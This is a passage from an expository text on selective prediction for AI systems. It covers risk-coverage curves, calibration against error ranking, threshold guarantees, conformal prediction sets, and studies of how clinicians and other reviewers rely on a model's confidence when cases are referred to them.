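Coverage is the share of cases the system decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower selective risk. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage.

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters to read reports of medical trials. For each question, the model classifies whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it, or made no significant difference. Three points on its curve are:

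| Share decided by the model | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |
| 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |

A person who checks the least confident fifth of the answers and corrects every mistake there removes 64 of the 89 errors.

The curve falls more steeply when confidence separates wrong answers from right ones more reliably, which a low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested models on content moderation with about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. The table compares four of the models when they decide every item and when they decide only the half they are most confident about.

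| Model | ECE | Error rate, all items | Error rate, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 25.5% | 12.0% |

OLMo's expected calibration error (ECE) is almost the same as Qwen's, yet OLMo gets a quarter of its most confident decisions wrong. It also missed 54% of the harmful items, the most of any general-purpose model in the test. Fitting a temperature cut every model's ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6 but did not change their risk-coverage curves, because with two classes a temperature does not change the order of the cases. Better calibration can even come with worse ranking of errors. For all six general-purpose models, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability but ranked the errors less well. A developer choosing a confidence score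 for referrals should therefore compare risk-coverage curves first and fix the calibration afterwards.

### A threshold with a guarantee

If confidence were perfectly calibrated, a system that acted alone only when its confidence was at least 0.9 would have an error rate of at most 10% on those cases, and no labelled cases would be needed to set the threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this threshold with GPT-4, which predicted which of two summaries people prefer. The target was for the model to agree with people on at least 90% of the cases it decided. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the 0.9 threshold met this target only 42% of the time. On a set of chatbot conversations, a threshold of 0.85 almost never met a target of 85%.

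The obvious fix, choosing the lowest threshold at which the error rate on some labelled cases is below the target, met the 90% target in only 47.5% of splits. If the true error rate at a threshold is right at the limit, the observed rate will be lower about half the time by chance, and a search for the lowest acceptable threshold tends to pick thresholds where this has happened.

Jung and colleagues replace the observed error rate with an upper confidence bound. If k of the n labelled cases above a threshold are errors, the bound is the highest error rate R at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

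R⁺ = max { R : P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ }

where Bin(n, R) is the number of errors in n cases that each go wrong with probability R. The search starts at the highest threshold and moves down, and it stops before the first threshold whose bound exceeds the target. Here is an invented example with a target error rate of 10% and δ = 0.1:

| Threshold | Cases above it | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Accept? |
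|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% | Yes |
| 0.95 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% | Yes |
| 0.90 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 11.5% | No |

The method gives a threshold of 0.95, while someone who looked only at the observed rates would have chosen 0.90. The fixed order also matters, because trying many thresholds in any order and keeping the best would make a false pass by chance more likely.

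The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled cases, the error rate among the cases the system decides alone will be at most the target. This guarantee requires new cases to come from the same population as the labelled ones. With 500 labelled cases and δ = 0.1, the method met the 90% target in 90.8% of splits, and the system decided 55.7% of the cases alone.

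That result came from a cascade, in which a small model decides the cases where its confidence meets a threshold and passes the rest to a stronger model with its own threshold. On the chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the cascade decided 63% of the cases, and GPT-4 handled only 17.5% of those. When GPT-4 decided every case alone, it agreed with people about 78% of the time.

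The guarantee holds even for poor confidence scores, but a poor score leaves the system with few cases to decide alone. To improve the score, Jung and colleagues showed the model a few past choices by one human annotator, repeated this for five annotators, and averaged the resulting probabilities. On one dataset this lowered GPT-4's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised its AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723.

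### How many cases a strict claim needs

An error rate of 10% may be fine for comparing summaries. For a decision that can kill someone it isn't, and the evidence required grows quickly as the permitted rate falls. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out r with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3 / r

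| Claim about the error rate | Cases needed if none is wrong | Cases needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Only cases above the threshold count towards the claimed error rate, so a system that decides 35% of its cases alone needs about 850 labelled cases in total to support a claim of 1%.

By this formula, the trial-reading model's 427 error-free answers would support an error rate below 0.7%. The actual support is weaker. The 35% point stands out because it had no errors, and a cut-off chosen after seeing the results needs to be tested on new data. Li also notes that questions about the same trial are not independent.

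Rare classes make the problem much worse. If 2% of patients have sepsis, a system that sends everyone home has an error rate of only 2%. The hospital therefore needs a claim about the septic patients, for instance that the system sends home fewer than 1% of them. Supporting that claim takes 299 septic patients with none missed, which means labelling about 15,000 patients chosen at random. Supporting a claim of fewer than 0.1% means labelling about 150,000. Since the miss rate concerns only septic patients, a hospital can reduce the labelling by taking known sepsis cases from its records, as long as past patients resemble future ones.

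ECE is little help here, because it averages over all the cases while the system acts on the most confident ones. The trial-reading model has an ECE of only 0.017. Of its 1,218 answers, 966 had a confidence above 93%. Their average confidence was 98.4%, but 97.4% of them were right. That gap of one percentage point means 25 errors where the confidences implied about 15, though part of the excess may be chance.

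### Returning several classes instead of one

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee. The system returns a set of classes, and the set is large enough to contain the true class in, say, 90% of cases. The appendix of *SAFER* (2025) describes the simplest version, split conformal prediction, which has three steps:

1. Take n labelled cases that played no part in training. Give each one a nonconformity score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. A high score means that the true class surprised the model.
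2. Sort the scores from low to high. For an error rate of α, take the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and 90% coverage, that is position 100 · 0.9, so the 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off.
3. For a new case, return every class for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the cut-off.

(Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the true class, not the share of cases that the system decides.) Suppose that the 90th smallest score is 0.85. The set then includes every class with a probability of at least 0.15:

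| P(safe) | P(harassment) | P(threat) | Set returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | Safe |
| 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | Safe, harassment |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | All three |

A natural rule is to act alone when the set has one class and to call a person otherwise.

The method works if the 99 labelled cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. This holds even if the model is bad or its probabilities are uncalibrated, although a bad model will produce large sets.

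Stated precisely, the guarantee is

P(true class is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

and the probability is taken over both the labelled cases and the new case. This leaves a good deal open. With one particular draw of 99 labelled cases, coverage in the long run could easily be 87% or 93%, since it varies between draws with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The threshold method of Jung and colleagues is stricter in this respect, because it limits how often an unlucky draw leads to a bad threshold.

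The guarantee is also an average over cases. In the sepsis example, always returning the set "no sepsis" gives 98% coverage, which satisfies a 90% guarantee but is wrong about every septic patient. Coverage could also average 90% by being 100% for four-fifths of patients and 50% for the rest. Setting a separate cut-off for each class or group fixes this, but each cut-off needs at least 9 labelled cases of its own for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. No version of the method guarantees that a particular patient's set contains the right diagnosis.

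A system that acts alone on single-class sets can be wrong more often than the overall coverage suggests, because large sets nearly always contain the true class and the errors are concentrated in the small ones. For example, if half the cases get a set containing every class and the other half get a single-class set, the single-class sets can be wrong 20% of the time and overall coverage will still be 90%. A developer who wants to automate the single-class cases should measure their error rate separately, using the bound from the previous method.

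A set can also be empty if no class reaches the cut-off. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets an empty set as a case too unusual for any class. With the simple score above, it may only mean that the model spread its probability evenly. Either is a good reason to call a person. Adaptive prediction sets, a variant described in *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025), add classes from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a calibrated level.

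In tests with language models, the sets generally achieve the promised coverage, but their size varies. *Conformal Sets in Multiple-Choice Question Answering under Black-Box Settings* (2025) used half of its questions for calibration and kept the average error below the chosen limit in every subject. The sets grew as the required coverage rose and were smaller for stronger models. Sets can become too large to be useful. *TECP* (2025) applied the method to open-ended questions, with ten sampled answers per question as the candidates. At 90% coverage, the average set contained close to nine of the ten.

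People seem to benefit from conformal prediction sets. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage. The varying size of a conformal set indicates how hard the case is. But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that nobody has defined the best way to use such a set. This objection is strongest when some errors do more harm than others, because a set that contains "benign" and "aggressive cancer" doesn't show whether the chance of cancer is 15% or 80%.

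### What people make of a model's confidence

When a system refers a case to a person, the outcome depends on how that person interprets the model's output. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Participants saw the model's answer and explanation, but not its internal probability. That probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, while participants' judgments reached only about 0.59 to 0.60. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors.

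Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording to the model's probability, so that a doubtful answer began with a phrase such as "I am not sure". People's judgements of the answers became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer even when they knew the model's was doubtful. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

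Showing people a wrong risk estimate can do harm. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases with a percentage estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. The table shows how often the residents recommended the right next step.

| Residents | Estimate fits the case | Estimate is wrong |
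|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

In the cancer cases, the less experienced residents fell from 92% to 48%. The study is small and its cases are synthetic. It also had no group without estimates, so it can't show whether correct percentages helped. Experience isn't always such good protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, in which a wrong suggestion cut the share of correctly rated mammograms from 82.3% to 45.5% even among the most experienced.

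Other people ignore good advice from an AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one only 10% of the time. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, although it cites earlier work in which confidence scores improved medical diagnosis. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet their accuracy after seeing its answers was only 49.8%, and explanations did not raise it further.

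Practice with feedback helps people interpret an AI's confidence. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) predicted over many rounds whether an AI was right, based only on the confidence it displayed. They learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence, and even for a version in which higher confidence meant lower accuracy. This is encouraging for work where outcomes are known quickly, but a loan officer who waits two years to learn of a default gets far less of that practice.

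### When the system withholds its answer

If wrong advice misleads people, the system could hide its answer in the cases it refers to them. Simulations of such systems usually assume that people then decide as they would have without any AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure described in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or any combination of the three.

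On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, the clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Replacing those predictions with the message that the model "defers to you" recovered part of the lost accuracy. But clinicians who saw the message failed to treat significantly more patients who needed treatment than they did without AI, which may be the more dangerous kind of error in respiratory failure.

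Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the system hid every wrong one. No real confidence threshold can do that, which makes the result more worrying. An earlier study, *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), found that telling people that the system has deferred affects their accuracy separately from showing them its prediction. A hospital should therefore test the wording of its referrals along with the threshold.

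### Hard cases and limited reviewers

The referred cases are the ones that the model found hard, and people often find them hard too. In the chatbot comparisons of Jung and colleagues, an average of 90.2% of human annotators sided with the majority on the cases that the system decided, but only 81.5% on those it declined. The error rate of the whole arrangement is

coverage · selective risk + (1 − coverage) · reviewer's error rate on the referred cases

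For the trial-reading model at 80% coverage, a perfect reviewer would reduce the total error rate from 7.3% to 2.1%. A reviewer who gets 5% of the referred cases wrong would reduce it to 3.0%, and one who gets 20% wrong would reduce it only to 6.0%, which is barely worth the effort of checking 243 answers. The formula can't use a reviewer's accuracy on ordinary cases, because that will usually be higher than their accuracy on referred ones.

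The same arithmetic applies if a larger model gives the second opinion. Li referred the small model's least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, which has almost eight times as many parameters but was not trained on this task. Referring 10% of the answers raised accuracy from 92.7% to 93.4%, but referring half lowered it to 87.7%. Gemma was right on only 37 of the 89 questions that the small model got wrong.

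Reviewers' time is also limited. To use it better in content moderation, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, simple model to predict whether the first model's label was right. It used the first model's token probabilities, its stated confidence, and whether it had reported missing evidence or a gap in the policy. On a text dataset where GPT-4o mini made 150 errors, a threshold on the top token probability sent 339 items to reviewers, while the second model sent 148. The reported scores imply that about 119 of the 339 and 105 of the 148 were errors, so the second model caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. The gains were smaller on a set of videos, and some models did not benefit.

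The financial savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues report that the rule lowered the cost from $127, for trusting every label, to $38. But their formula adds the cost of each missed error and also subtracts the avoided loss for each one caught, which counts the same benefit twice. They set the price of a review at 64% of the cost of an error. With the same review price and each error counted only once, the total is about $118. Reviews at that price save money only if more than 64% of the referred items are errors, and here about 71% were. The case for referral is much stronger where an error costs a hundred times as much as a review.

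Their rule also gives a reason for each referral. Items with missing evidence go to senior reviewers, while items that the policy doesn't clearly cover prompt a change to the policy, which can prevent similar referrals later.

A threshold that ignores staffing may be impossible to follow. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) criticises referral methods that send each case to whoever is most accurate, because they would give one excellent fraud analyst the entire workload. It would be better to reserve that analyst for the cases colleagues are most likely to get wrong. When there are more referrals than reviewers can handle, the cases where review reduces expected loss the most are not always those with the lowest confidence. In the screening programme from earlier, each review adds a loss of 0.5. For a patient with a 40% risk, the best automatic decision has an expected loss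 of 0.6, so a review reduces the loss by 0.1. For a patient with a 10% risk, the expected loss is 0.9, so a review reduces it by 0.4, even though the model is much surer of that patient's class.

Referral also affects what the organisation can learn, because it sees a reviewer's judgement only on the cases it refers. It may never find out whether the system was right about the others, just as a lender doesn't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Where the truth can be established afterwards, the organisation can send reviewers a random sample of the cases the system decided alone, without showing them its answer. By the earlier formula, about 300 such checks without an error would support an error rate below 1%.
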